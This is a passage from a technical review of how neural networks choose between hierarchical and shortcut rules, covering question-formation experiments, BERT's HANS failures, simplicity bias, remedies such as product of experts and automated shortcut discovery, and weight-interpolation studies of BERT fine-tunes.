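- **Hierarchical rule:** move the auxiliary of the main clause.

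The rules differ on "My walrus that will eat can giggle", where "will" comes first but belongs to the relative clause "that will eat". The hierarchical rule gives the correct question, "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?", while the linear rule gives "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?" The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children learn the hierarchical rule even though they may never hear such questions, so they must have an innate constraint that excludes linear rules. Other researchers dispute both that these questions are rare and that such a constraint is needed.

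Neural networks have no such constraint, so McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, tested which rule they would learn. The training set had 120,000 sentences built from a 66-word vocabulary. A marker at the end of each sentence indicated whether the network should repeat it or turn it into a question. Sentences with a relative clause on the subject appeared only with the repeat marker, so the networks could learn that such sentences exist but had no examples of questions made from them.

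The test required the networks to produce exactly those questions. Even the best type of network got only about 13% of them completely right, because the networks often repeated, dropped or confused words. McCoy and colleagues therefore scored only the first word, the auxiliary that the network moved. This is enough to tell the rules apart when the sentence's two auxiliaries differ.

### Small changes in architecture

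The networks were recurrent, meaning they process a sentence one word at a time and update a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each word. McCoy and colleagues compared three ways of updating it: the simple recurrent network (SRN), and the GRU and LSTM, which add gates that control what the network retains. They tested each with and without attention, a mechanism that gives a network access to its earlier hidden states while it produces the output. With 100 seeds for each of these six architectures and two versions of the language, they trained 1,200 networks.

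Only the GRU with attention strongly preferred the main-clause auxiliary. Without attention, the GRU chose the first auxiliary nearly every time. Most LSTMs did too, but one LSTM with attention followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly. All six architectures chose the main-clause auxiliary more often in the version of the language where auxiliaries had to agree with their subjects, as in "the walrus does" and "the walruses do". Agreement is a clue that sentence structure matters, but it doesn't show which auxiliary to move.

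The GRU's success suggested that a network could learn the hierarchical rule without a built-in preference for sentence structure. A larger study by the same researchers, *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020), cast doubt on this. It compared the location-based attention used in 2018, which selects positions in the input without using their content, with content-based attention, which does use it. The table shows how often the median network of each type began the question with the main-clause auxiliary.

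| Type of network | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | – | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

The SRN without attention has no figure because it failed the ordinary test. Changing the kind of attention reversed the GRU's preference and had the opposite effect on the SRN. Among SRNs with content-based attention, the share ranged from 17% to 90% depending on the seed.

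McCoy and colleagues traced part of the difference between the GRU and the LSTM to a single operation that limits values to between −1 and 1. The GRU applies it to its hidden values, but one of the LSTM's internal vectors has no limit, which makes it easier for the LSTM to count words and so track their positions. With location-based attention, adding the limit to the LSTM raised its share from 5% to 43%, and removing it from the GRU lowered the GRU's share from 78% to 54%.

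A different task showed that none of these networks had a general preference for sentence structure. The networks had to put sentences such as "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, "zebra", and gives "swims". The linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, "yaks", and gives "swim". Every recurrent network in the table that passed the ordinary test, including the GRU that had done well on questions, followed the linear rule, with a median of at most 4% of verbs correct.

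The only network that followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks received a correct parse tree for each sentence and used it both to read the input and to write the output. It scored 99% on questions and 94% on tense. With incorrect trees it scored 5% and 7%. An ordinary GRU that received the correct structure as brackets in the text scored 35% and 0%. The tree-based network could still learn the linear rule when the training examples required it, so its structure only made it prefer the hierarchical rule. SPINN also used parse trees but gained little from them on HANS, perhaps because MNLI favours the shortcut, while these training sets were neutral between the two rules.

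### Evidence from other sentences

Later researchers repeated the question task with transformers, the type of network used in BERT and current language models. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) describes how the conclusions changed. A 2021 study found that transformers learn the linear rule. In 2023, other researchers found that transformers can switch to the hierarchical rule if training continues long after their accuracy on ordinary test sentences has stopped improving. A 2024 study found that this happens only when the network learns to predict every word of the text.

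Qin and colleagues kept the architecture and training method fixed and changed the sentences that the network had to repeat. Some were right-branching, with any relative clause at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". Others were centre-embedded, with a relative clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". A network can predict the verb's form from the word just before it in right-branching sentences, but has to connect the verb to a more distant subject in centre-embedded ones.

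For each training set they trained 50 networks with different seeds, and every network scored 100% on the ordinary test. When the training set had no centre-embedded sentences to repeat, none of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule for questions. When all the sentences to repeat were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured that rule. The sentences to repeat therefore determined which rule the networks used for questions, even though they never showed how to form one. Centre-embedded sentences do not always lead networks to the hierarchical rule, since McCoy, Frank and Linzen's recurrent networks had also repeated them and mostly chose the linear rule.

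Mixing the two kinds of sentence made the outcome less predictable. To measure how much a network's behaviour changed during training, Qin and colleagues tested it every 2,000 steps on the questions where the rules differ and calculated its total variation:

TV = (1/|T|) Σₜ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

Here Accₜ is the accuracy at test t, and |T| is the number of tests. A network that alternates between 20% and 80% has a total variation of about 0.6, while one that stays at either level has a total variation of zero. All the stable networks ended at about 0% or 100%, so each had learned one rule completely. With 10% right-branching sentences in the mixture, some seeds led to one rule, some to the other, and some to networks that kept fluctuating.

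The variety of sentence structures also mattered. When the centre-embedded sentences had fewer than 5 different syntax trees, training was stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20 trees, their behaviour fluctuated. With 50 or more, they reliably learned the general rule. The same three patterns appeared when 99% of the sentences were right-branching, except that the networks settled on the linear rule.

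Although MNLI also mixes many pairs that support the overlap rule with a few that contradict it, fluctuation during training can explain only a little of the variation in BERT's HANS results. Choosing the best moment in each run barely reduced that variation. Qin and colleagues also caution that results from small artificial grammars may not apply to larger models.

### Pretraining and the preference for grammar

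Pretraining could help a model choose a grammatical rule in two ways, by teaching it to recognise grammatical features or by making it more likely to use them. The question networks show that a model can recognise a feature without using it. McCoy and colleagues could recover the main-clause auxiliary from the hidden states of every type of GRU and LSTM, including those that moved the wrong auxiliary.

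Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured both effects in RoBERTa. They created 20 classification tasks, each pairing one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. In one task, every training sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 had neither. Each test sentence had only one of the two features. The linguistic bias score is the correlation between a model's answers and the grammatical feature on the test sentences. It is 1 if the model always follows the grammatical feature, −1 if it always follows the surface feature, and 0 if it favours neither.

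They pretrained three models on each of four amounts of text, from one million to one billion words, and added the published RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. When the labels depended on a single feature, most models learned the task almost perfectly, although two of the grammatical features required at least 100 million words of pretraining text. But when a grammatical feature and a surface feature both fitted the training data, every model pretrained on up to a billion words mainly followed the surface feature. Only the published RoBERTa regularly followed the grammatical feature, and it still often followed the surface one.

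Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with ones in which the surface feature gave the wrong label. The table shows roughly what share each model needed before it began to rely more on the grammatical feature than on the surface one.

| Words of pretraining | Clarifying examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1% |
| 10 million | 0.3% to 1% |
| 100 million | 0.3% to 1% |
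| 1 billion | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | about 0% |

The results also depended on the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length even without clarifying examples, but they strongly preferred to classify by capital letters. The last row of the table is less certain than the others because it comes from one published model, which, unlike the others, was also trained on news and web text. The improvement may therefore come partly from the kind of text and not just the amount.

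The kind of training text seems to matter. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) trained networks on speech to children, which did not substantially improve their choice of auxiliary in questions, whereas training on large collections of web text had done so in earlier work.

A preference learned from one language also transfers poorly to another. In October 2026, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, trained a small transformer on one language, with or without sentences that distinguish the hierarchical agreement rule from the linear one. They then froze most of its weights and trained it on English text without such sentences. Including the distinguishing sentences in German raised accuracy on artificial English test sentences by 1.7 points, and including them in Japanese raised it by 0.5, with chance at 50%. When the first language was also English, the gain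 was only 5.5 points, and it fell to 0.8 when each word had a different code in the two stages. The network's learning about agreement thus depended largely on familiar words.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) ran a similar experiment using examples in a prompt. It gave two OpenAI models examples from MNLI whose labels fitted both entailment and a surface feature. The davinci model tended to follow surface features such as word overlap, while text-davinci-002, which was also trained to follow instructions, tended to follow entailment. That training may have included similar tasks.

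### How easily a model can extract a feature

The HANS results did not explain why BERT failed on pairs with swapped roles even though researchers could recover who did what to whom from its internal values with over 90% accuracy. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that whether a model uses a feature depends on how easily it can extract that feature compared with competing features, and on how much evidence the training data contain against those competing features.

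They measured ease of extraction by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to communicate a feature's labels to someone who already has the model's representations of the sentences. To calculate it, they trained a classifier on a small block of examples, counted the bits needed to correct its predictions for the next block, added that block to the training data and repeated. The total is low if the classifier learns the feature quickly, because its predictions then need few corrections. For a shortcut s and a valid feature t, the ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t) is high when the valid feature is easy to extract compared with the shortcut.

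Lovering and colleagues first used sequences of ten numbers, where the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the valid feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples had the shortcut without the valid feature. When the valid feature was that the first and last numbers were equal, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when such counterexamples were a large part of the data.

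They then fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 pairs of features. For example, the valid feature might be that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut that the noun just before the verb is singular. For each pair, they found the smallest share of counterexamples that let the model perform almost perfectly. The easier the valid feature was to extract, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between the ratio and this share was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the valid feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models could learn to use it without any counterexamples.

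This would explain BERT's failure on HANS if word overlap is much easier to extract than who did what. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found that only 0.07% of MNLI's training pairs contradict the overlap rule, less than the smallest non-zero share in either experiment. But Lovering and colleagues did not measure these features on MNLI, and they acknowledge that their correlations do not show that ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature. To test causation, researchers could change how easily a model can extract a feature before fine-tuning, then check whether this changes which feature it uses.

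### The preference for simple features

Image classifiers show a similar preference in a more extreme form. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used pictures that combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label, but the trained networks relied only on the digit. The paper also used an artificial dataset with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each enough to determine the label by itself. Scrambling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones had no effect.

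*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared several equally valid cues. In the training pictures, each label had its own colour, shape, size and orientation. The test pictures combined these in new ways, so the network's answer showed which cue it had used. Three very different architectures, each trained ten times, relied mainly on colour. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks used size instead.

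To estimate how complex each cue was, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest network of one type that could learn it. Colour required about 1,200 weights, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. This matches the order in which a network of the same type preferred them. They explain the match with an earlier theoretical result about networks with randomly chosen weights. The probability p(f) that such a network computes a function f has an approximate upper limit:

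p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the length of the shortest description of the function f, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. Because the limit falls exponentially with complexity, far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complex ones. Training is therefore more likely to end at a simple function.

However, "simple" has no single meaning in this research. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several non-equivalent definitions, such as how smoothly a function varies and how sensitive it is to small changes in the input. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that the best-known demonstrations use partly artificial data because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. *Position* (2026), a paper on how networks change during training, suggests that the real bias may be towards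 patterns that are unusually frequent in the data, which may often happen to be simple.

The RoBERTa results are also evidence against a fixed ranking of features by simplicity. With enough pretraining, the model usually preferred the grammatical form of a verb to the presence of "the", even though the presence of "the" is much easier to describe. Ease of extraction explains this better because it depends on what a particular model has already learned.

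In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue that which rule a network learns depends on both the rule's simplicity and the amount of training data. They treat learning as an attempt to minimise the length of a message that describes a rule and then corrects its errors on the training data. A shortcut has a short description, but if it is wrong on a fixed share of examples, the corrections get longer as the dataset grows. A more complex rule that makes fewer errors has a longer description, but the description doesn't grow with the dataset, so with enough data the whole message is shorter. If the shortcut is never wrong in training, it still gives the shorter message however much data of the same kind is added. The theory also predicts that more data can sometimes do harm, by leading a network to learn complex cues that are unreliable elsewhere.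 In their experiments on partly artificial data, networks switched features in the order the theory predicts.

### Separating architecture, data and optimization

A network may learn a shortcut because its architecture makes the shortcut easy to compute, because the shortcut gives right answers on the training data, or because optimization, the process that adjusts the weights, tends to produce it. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one factor while keeping the other two fixed.

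The data can't fully explain which rule a network learns, because when several cues are equally valid, as in the experiment with colours and shapes, the data don't favour any of them. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) makes a similar point with photographs in which the background partly predicts the type of bird. It compares trained networks with an ideal classifier that gives each feature the weight its predictive value justifies. As the background became more predictive, the networks' reliance on it increased far more than the ideal classifier's.

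The best evidence that architecture affects which rule a network learns is the experiment that limited the LSTM's internal values, because it changed one operation and kept the task and training procedure the same. But architecture can't easily explain why three very different networks all preferred colour.

When networks with the same architecture and data learn different rules, as the SRNs with different seeds did, optimization must be responsible. The choice of optimization algorithm can matter too. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that networks usually learn simpler mappings faster. One image network, a ResNet, did so when trained with the standard algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, but learned more complex mappings faster when trained with Adam, a common alternative. The preference for simplicity therefore doesn't depend on architecture alone.

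One theory is that networks prefer simple functions because more settings of the weights produce them. It attributes the preference mainly to the architecture, which determines how many settings produce each function. Scimeca and colleagues tested the theory by taking networks that each used one cue, changing their weights by various amounts and retraining them. Networks that used colour returned to colour even after large changes, while those that used orientation soon switched to colour. This fits the theory but doesn't rule out optimization as the cause, because the result depends on where training leads from each starting point.

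For pretrained models, the three explanations overlap. The pretraining text affects fine-tuning only through the weights it produces, so we can attribute its effect either to data or to where optimization starts. With that caveat, the evidence suggests that BERT failed on HANS mainly because of its training data, since the same model did well once its training included pairs like those in HANS.

Researchers still can't use these explanations to predict which rules a new architecture will tend to learn. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (November 2026), the only precise way to compare the biases of two architectures is to train and test them, even when they differ only in the simple function applied to each unit's output.

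## 2019 to 2026: attempts to train the shortcuts away

If BERT fails on HANS mainly because of its training data, changing that data should help. Researchers cannot simply pick a model without the shortcut from BERT's Rashomon set, so they have tried to make training produce one. They have added counterexamples to the data, changed the quantity that training minimises and, more recently, used language models to search for shortcuts automatically. A higher HANS score is not enough to show that a remedy works, because a model can learn the sentence types in the test and keep the old rule for everything else.

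### Adding counterexamples

In the original HANS study, McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates and added them to MNLI's training data. None of the new pairs appeared in the test. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. MNLI accuracy fell for the two weakest models, from 72.4% to 66.0% for DA and from 67.0% to 63.9% for SPINN.

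To check whether BERT had only memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues tested it on templates they had left out of the added data. BERT did well on some, such as sentences that open with "certainly" or "probably". But when the added data included non-entailed passives and no entailed ones, it got 0% of the entailed passives right. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

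The added pairs also helped on an outside test in which two animals in a comparison swap places. The improvement was large on short sentences but modest on long ones, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short.

McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably represents the relevant grammar but does not use it for inference. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* tests this. If BERT does represent the grammar, a few examples of one construction should improve its results on others. Otherwise, it should need many examples of each.

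The researchers took sentences from MNLI, swapped subject and object, and labelled the result as not entailed. For instance, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training set. Adding 405 pairs raised the share of MNLI's training pairs that contradict the overlap rule only from 0.07% to about 0.17%, but accuracy on non-entailed relative clauses rose from 33% to 83%. The table gives other results for the largest set, averaged over 15 runs.

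| Non-entailed HANS pairs | MNLI only | With 1,215 swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs for the overlap rule | 28% | 73% |
| Subject-object swap | 19% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | 41% | 89% |
| Passive | 1% | 13% |
| The managers heard the secretary resigned. → The managers heard the secretary. | 2% | 50% |

MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. The researchers made the added pairs only by swapping and used a different vocabulary from HANS, so the gains on other constructions are unlikely to have come from familiarity with the test. Adding pairs with shuffled words and random labels did not help, so the grammar of the examples mattered.

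However, accuracy on the entailed overlap pairs fell to about the same level as on the non-entailed ones. If both were near 73%, BERT now answered "non-entailment" for about 27% of the entailed pairs, up from at most 7%. In that case, it gave that answer about 46 percentage points more often for non-entailed pairs than for entailed ones, compared with 21 to 28 points before. This is an improvement, but a smaller one than the rise in accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% suggests.

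Passives remained the exception. Adding passive pairs left accuracy on passives at 1%, compared with 13% from adding swapped pairs, so BERT may lack some of the grammar it needs to interpret them. The swapped pairs gave BERT a better rule, but it still doesn't identify who did what to whom in every construction.

### Product of experts

Product of experts leaves the data unchanged and alters the training objective. It uses a second, deliberately limited model that knows only the shortcut. For each training pair, the procedure multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, rescales the products so that they add up to 1, and computes the loss from the result. The formula that Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, give for one example is equivalent to:

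L = −log [ s(y) m(y) / Σₖ s(k) m(k) ]

Here s is the shortcut model's probability, m is the main model's, y is the right label, and k ranges over all the labels. After training, the main model is used without the shortcut model.

Suppose there are two labels and the shortcut model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 when the words overlap completely and 0.5 otherwise. The main model still gives each label 0.5. The strength of the learning signal is the size of the slope of the loss with respect to the main model's log-odds, which equals 1 minus the probability of the right label.

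| Pair | Right label | Shortcut model's probability for it | Loss: ordinary | Loss: product | Signal: ordinary | Signal: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. → The actor paid the judge. | entailment | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The actor was paid by the judge. → The actor paid the judge. | non-entailment | 0.1 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The artist called the senator. → The senator slept. | non-entailment | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

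In ordinary training, the first two pairs count equally. With the product, the counterexample counts nine times as much.

On MNLI, this can cancel the incentive to learn the overlap rule. The rule is right on 2,158 of the 2,419 training pairs it applies to, so a well-calibrated shortcut model would give "entailment" a probability of 0.892 on these pairs. In ordinary training, a main model that gives entailment a probability of 0.5 receives a total signal of 2,158 × 0.5 = 1,079 towards entailment and 261 × 0.5 ≈ 131 against it. With the product, the totals are 2,158 × 0.108 ≈ 233 towards entailment and 261 × 0.892 ≈ 233 against. Overlap alone no longer pushes the main model either way, and the model can reduce the loss on these pairs only by using something else that separates them. The disadvantage is that the signal from evidence for valid inference in the 2,158 pairs shrinks too.

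*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applied the method to BERT and RoBERTa. The shortcut model for BERT used only the presence or absence of nine surface features in each pair, including several measures of word overlap. The table gives means over three seeds, with standard deviations for the overlap pairs.

| Model and training | Non-entailed: overlap | subsequence | constituent | HANS overall |
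|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 9.5% ± 9.8 | 1.4% | 5.3% | 52.4% |
| BERT, product of experts | 54.3% ± 18.9 | 15.3% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 80.5% ± 5.5 | 30.2% | 40.7% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 88.4% ± 2.9 | 36.4% | 52.0% | 78.0% |

BERT's MNLI accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 83.7%. We can calculate from the table that its accuracy on entailed HANS pairs fell from about 99% to 95%, so BERT did not gain much by answering "non-entailment" more often. RoBERTa without the new objective still did better than BERT with it, so pretraining made more difference here than the change of objective.

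The three runs behind BERT's average differed widely on the non-entailed overlap pairs, scoring 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4%, while their MNLI scores had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. The weakest repaired run did worse than the best of the 100 ordinary BERT runs in the 2019 experiment, which reached 55%. The repair therefore raised the average without removing the multiplicity. It may have widened the spread, but three runs are too few to be sure, and scores close to zero have less room to vary.

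### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Both remedies require somebody to know the shortcut in advance. Ravuru and Srivastava automate this step in four stages:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches from a sample of 5,000 MNLI pairs, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, such as a check for "no" or "never" in the hypothesis.
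2. The program repairs faulty code, merges duplicates, and keeps patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the sample. This reduced 625 proposals to ten.
3. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove a pattern without changing the right label, and a second language model checks the label. If the classifier's probability for the label that the pattern predicts falls reliably by more than three points, the classifier relies on the pattern.
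4. The confirmed patterns become the input to a remedy such as product of experts.

Three of the ten patterns measure word overlap, six involve negation or words such as "always", and one compares sentence lengths. BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six. The pattern with the strongest link to a label combines "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It had no clear effect on either model, but this is weak evidence that they ignore the cue, since the test used just 27 pairs and could easily have missed a small effect.

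The third stage is more informative than a correlation, but it doesn't isolate each pattern. A rewrite often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of any one of them. In a strict human check of 50 rewritten MNLI pairs, five no longer matched their original label.

The same test can also measure how well a remedy worked. Product of experts reduced but did not eliminate BERT's measured reliance on the patterns. The average reduction was 52%, again with a large spread between seeds (23 points).

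MNLI is also an easy test, because GPT-4o's training text probably included papers about MNLI. In a better test, on a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, the procedure found patterns, such as frequent use of "you", that weren't on the dataset's own list of sensitive features. The procedure can't find a shortcut that nobody can write as a simple check on the text, such as a writing style.

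Ravuru and Srivastava also tried product of experts with simpler lists of cues, such as the single words most strongly linked to a label. BERT then scored about 40% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, 14 points below its average with the discovered patterns. But they ran these comparisons with only one seed, and the gap is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses edits for training as well as testing. The procedure proposes kinds of edit that should not change the correct label, such as a new background for a photograph, and measures how much each changes the model's output compared with irrelevant edits. It then checks a sample of the edits that matter, retrains the model on edited inputs, and repeats the search until no edit has an unusual effect.

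This worked well on photographs that Alavi already had exact tools to edit, and less well when a generative model made the edits. In the MNLI experiment, a language model rewrote training pairs in 12 ways, for instance by adding negation or changing names. Ordinary BERT scored 59.0% on HANS, and training on all 12 kinds of rewrite raised this to 64.7%. Choosing rewrites by automatically analysing the model's mistakes gave 62.8%. That search confirmed only features of style and missed word overlap, a shortcut researchers had identified seven years earlier. At most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were non-entailed pairs with complete overlap, the kind HANS tests.

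Training on edited examples is also risky, because some edits change the right answer by mistake. When Alavi's edits to photographs of birds removed only the background shortcut, accuracy on the hardest group was 93.4%. It fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edits replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label. Ravuru and Srivastava avoid this risk by using their rewritten pairs only to measure reliance on shortcuts.

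### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Ravichander and colleagues built six small datasets, each with a valid feature and two shortcuts. They trained BERT to avoid one shortcut and left the other in place, as would happen if researchers did not know about it. In one dataset, the task was to recognise synonyms, so "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails the same sentence with "illness" in place of "sickness". The known shortcut was the verb, which was changed from "hate" to "like" in some entailed pairs and to "love" in some non-entailed ones. The hidden shortcut was a phrase at the start of each sentence, either "What we think" or "What we believe", which was the same in both sentences only in entailed pairs.

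The table shows how often BERT's answer agreed with each shortcut in that dataset. A value of 50% means the shortcut had no influence. The last column gives accuracy on pairs with neither shortcut.

| Training | Known shortcut | Hidden shortcut | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 75% | 68% |
| Reweighting | 49% | 100% | 67% |
| Product of experts | 50% | 100% | 70% |
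| Confidence regularization | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Reweighting gives less weight to examples that the known shortcut gets right, and confidence regularization trains the model to be less certain about them. All three methods greatly reduced the known shortcut's influence, but BERT mostly switched to the hidden one and hardly improved at the task. A test for the known shortcut alone would miss this switch. Reliance on the hidden shortcut rose in all six datasets with reweighting and product of experts, but in only three with confidence regularization. These datasets are artificial, and the hidden shortcut was easy to learn, so the result shows that such a switch can happen but not how often it happens on MNLI.

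Training a model to avoid a shortcut also doesn't give it an ability it lacks. On further datasets with only one shortcut, product of experts removed the shortcut's influence, but accuracy at resolving pronouns that require common sense rose only from 50.3% to 52.8%, close to chance.

Alavi offers a simple account of why accuracy on particular inputs can fall when training removes a shortcut. In a linear model, each feature adds to the score for the right answer when it points that way and subtracts from it when it misleads. The model is right if the total is positive:

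total = valid feature + remaining shortcuts that agree − remaining shortcuts that mislead

The next table shows an invented case in which the valid feature has strength 2, shortcut A has 1.5 and shortcut B has 3.

| Input | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts agree | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| A misleads, B agrees | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| A agrees, B misleads | 0.5 | −1 (wrong) | 3.5 |
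| Both mislead | −2.5 (wrong) | −1 (wrong) | 0.5 |

Removing A makes the model get the third input wrong, because A had been offsetting B. The worst total still improves, from −2.5 to −1, and Alavi proves that it always does in the linear model. Removing only B makes the model get every input right, because the valid feature then outweighs A, the only remaining shortcut.

Neural networks behaved much as this account predicts. In the bird photographs, both the background and a watermark helped predict the class. When Alavi removed only the watermark shortcut, accuracy on photographs with a misleading background fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. Removing both shortcuts raised the lowest accuracy for any group from 66.5% to 98.2%.

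### Whether every shortcut should go

A shortcut can carry real information, as the ink marks in the skin-cancer photographs did, and removing it then lowers accuracy wherever the cue still predicts the label. Alavi added four marks to pictures of cats and dogs, such as a tint and a border, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. An ordinary network was right on 99.2% of similar pictures but on none of those where all four marks matched the wrong label. Removing all four shortcuts raised the worst result to 70.9% but lowered accuracy on the familiar kind of picture to 73.0%. The ordinary network is therefore much better if the marks keep predicting the label wherever people use it, but the repaired one is safer if they might not.

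Word overlap is a different problem because a competent reader needs it too. Training should therefore stop a model from relying on overlap alone, without teaching it to ignore overlap. Adding counterexamples suits this aim well because the new pairs keep the overlap but change the word order.

People can reasonably disagree about whether some other cues are shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava's test measures whether a classifier relies on a word, but people still have to decide whether it should. They argue that words such as "excellent" are part of a film review's sentiment, and their test found no reliance on particular words of this kind. This finding is limited because a rewrite has to keep the review positive, so it presumably expresses the praise in some other way. In the toxic comments, however, Ravuru and Srivastava count "idiot" and "stupid" as shortcuts, although an insult is surely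 evidence of toxicity.

Mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation are harder to judge. They predict toxicity in that dataset, but a classifier that relies on them will flag harmless comments about these groups. With product of experts, using the discovered patterns instead of the simpler word lists made BERT more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight groups and less accurate on toxic ones. Average accuracy over the 16 categories differed by less than 0.6 points. Choosing between the two classifiers means deciding whether it is worse to flag a harmless comment or to miss a toxic one.

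## 2022 to 2025: differences found in weights and algorithms

A stress test can only reveal differences that researchers thought to test for. They can also compare networks directly, by their weights or by the steps that lead to an answer. Researchers have compared the weights and internal values of BERT models without working out the whole computation. They have proposed complete algorithms for much smaller networks that do arithmetic, but disagree about some of those algorithms.

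### Mixing the weights of two BERTs

McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERTs had nearly equal MNLI scores but very different HANS scores. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, mixed the weights of these models in pairs. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two models, the mixture is:

θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

Juneja and colleagues used linear interpolation, which mixes two models' weights along the straight line between them. They moved the mixing proportion α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and measured each mixture's loss on 512 MNLI pairs. At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two models' corresponding weights.

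A mixture of two good models can be bad. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. With weights of 1 and 4, or of 4 and 1, it multiplies the input by 4. The average of the two networks has weights of 2.5 and 2.5, so it multiplies the input by 6.25. Researchers call a rise in loss between two models a barrier. Its height is the most by which a mixture's loss exceeds the same mixture of the two models' losses:

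BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − (αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂))]

Here L is the loss. This measure can miss a bump, as in an invented example:

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

No mixture is worse than the two models at the ends, so the barrier height is zero. But there are two low points with a bump between them, and training that reaches one may not reach the other. Juneja and colleagues therefore define the convexity gap as the highest barrier on any part of the line:

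CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over β and γ of BH(βθ₁ + (1 − β)θ₂, γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂)

In the example, the highest barrier lies between α = 0.25 and α = 0.75. The loss is 0.40 at both points and 0.46 in the middle, so the convexity gap is 0.06.

### Two clusters of models

A clustering algorithm that used the convexity gap as a distance divided the 100 models into groups of 88 and 12. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for each group.

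| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4% ± 0.2 | 83.9% ± 0.2 |
| Non-entailed HANS pairs for the overlap rule | 30.1% ± 11.0 | 9.6% ± 3.3 |

All 12 models in the smaller cluster scored below about 16% on these HANS pairs. A model's position relative to the two clusters also predicted its accuracy on them. The absolute correlation was 0.65 even when Juneja and colleagues measured convexity gaps on only 256 MNLI pairs, and it was higher with 512. It was 0.49 when they used barrier height instead.

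The clustering used only MNLI data, and gaps measured on the training pairs also predicted HANS accuracy. Researchers can therefore use ordinary data to detect that two groups of models generalize differently, but they still need a test like HANS to find out how.

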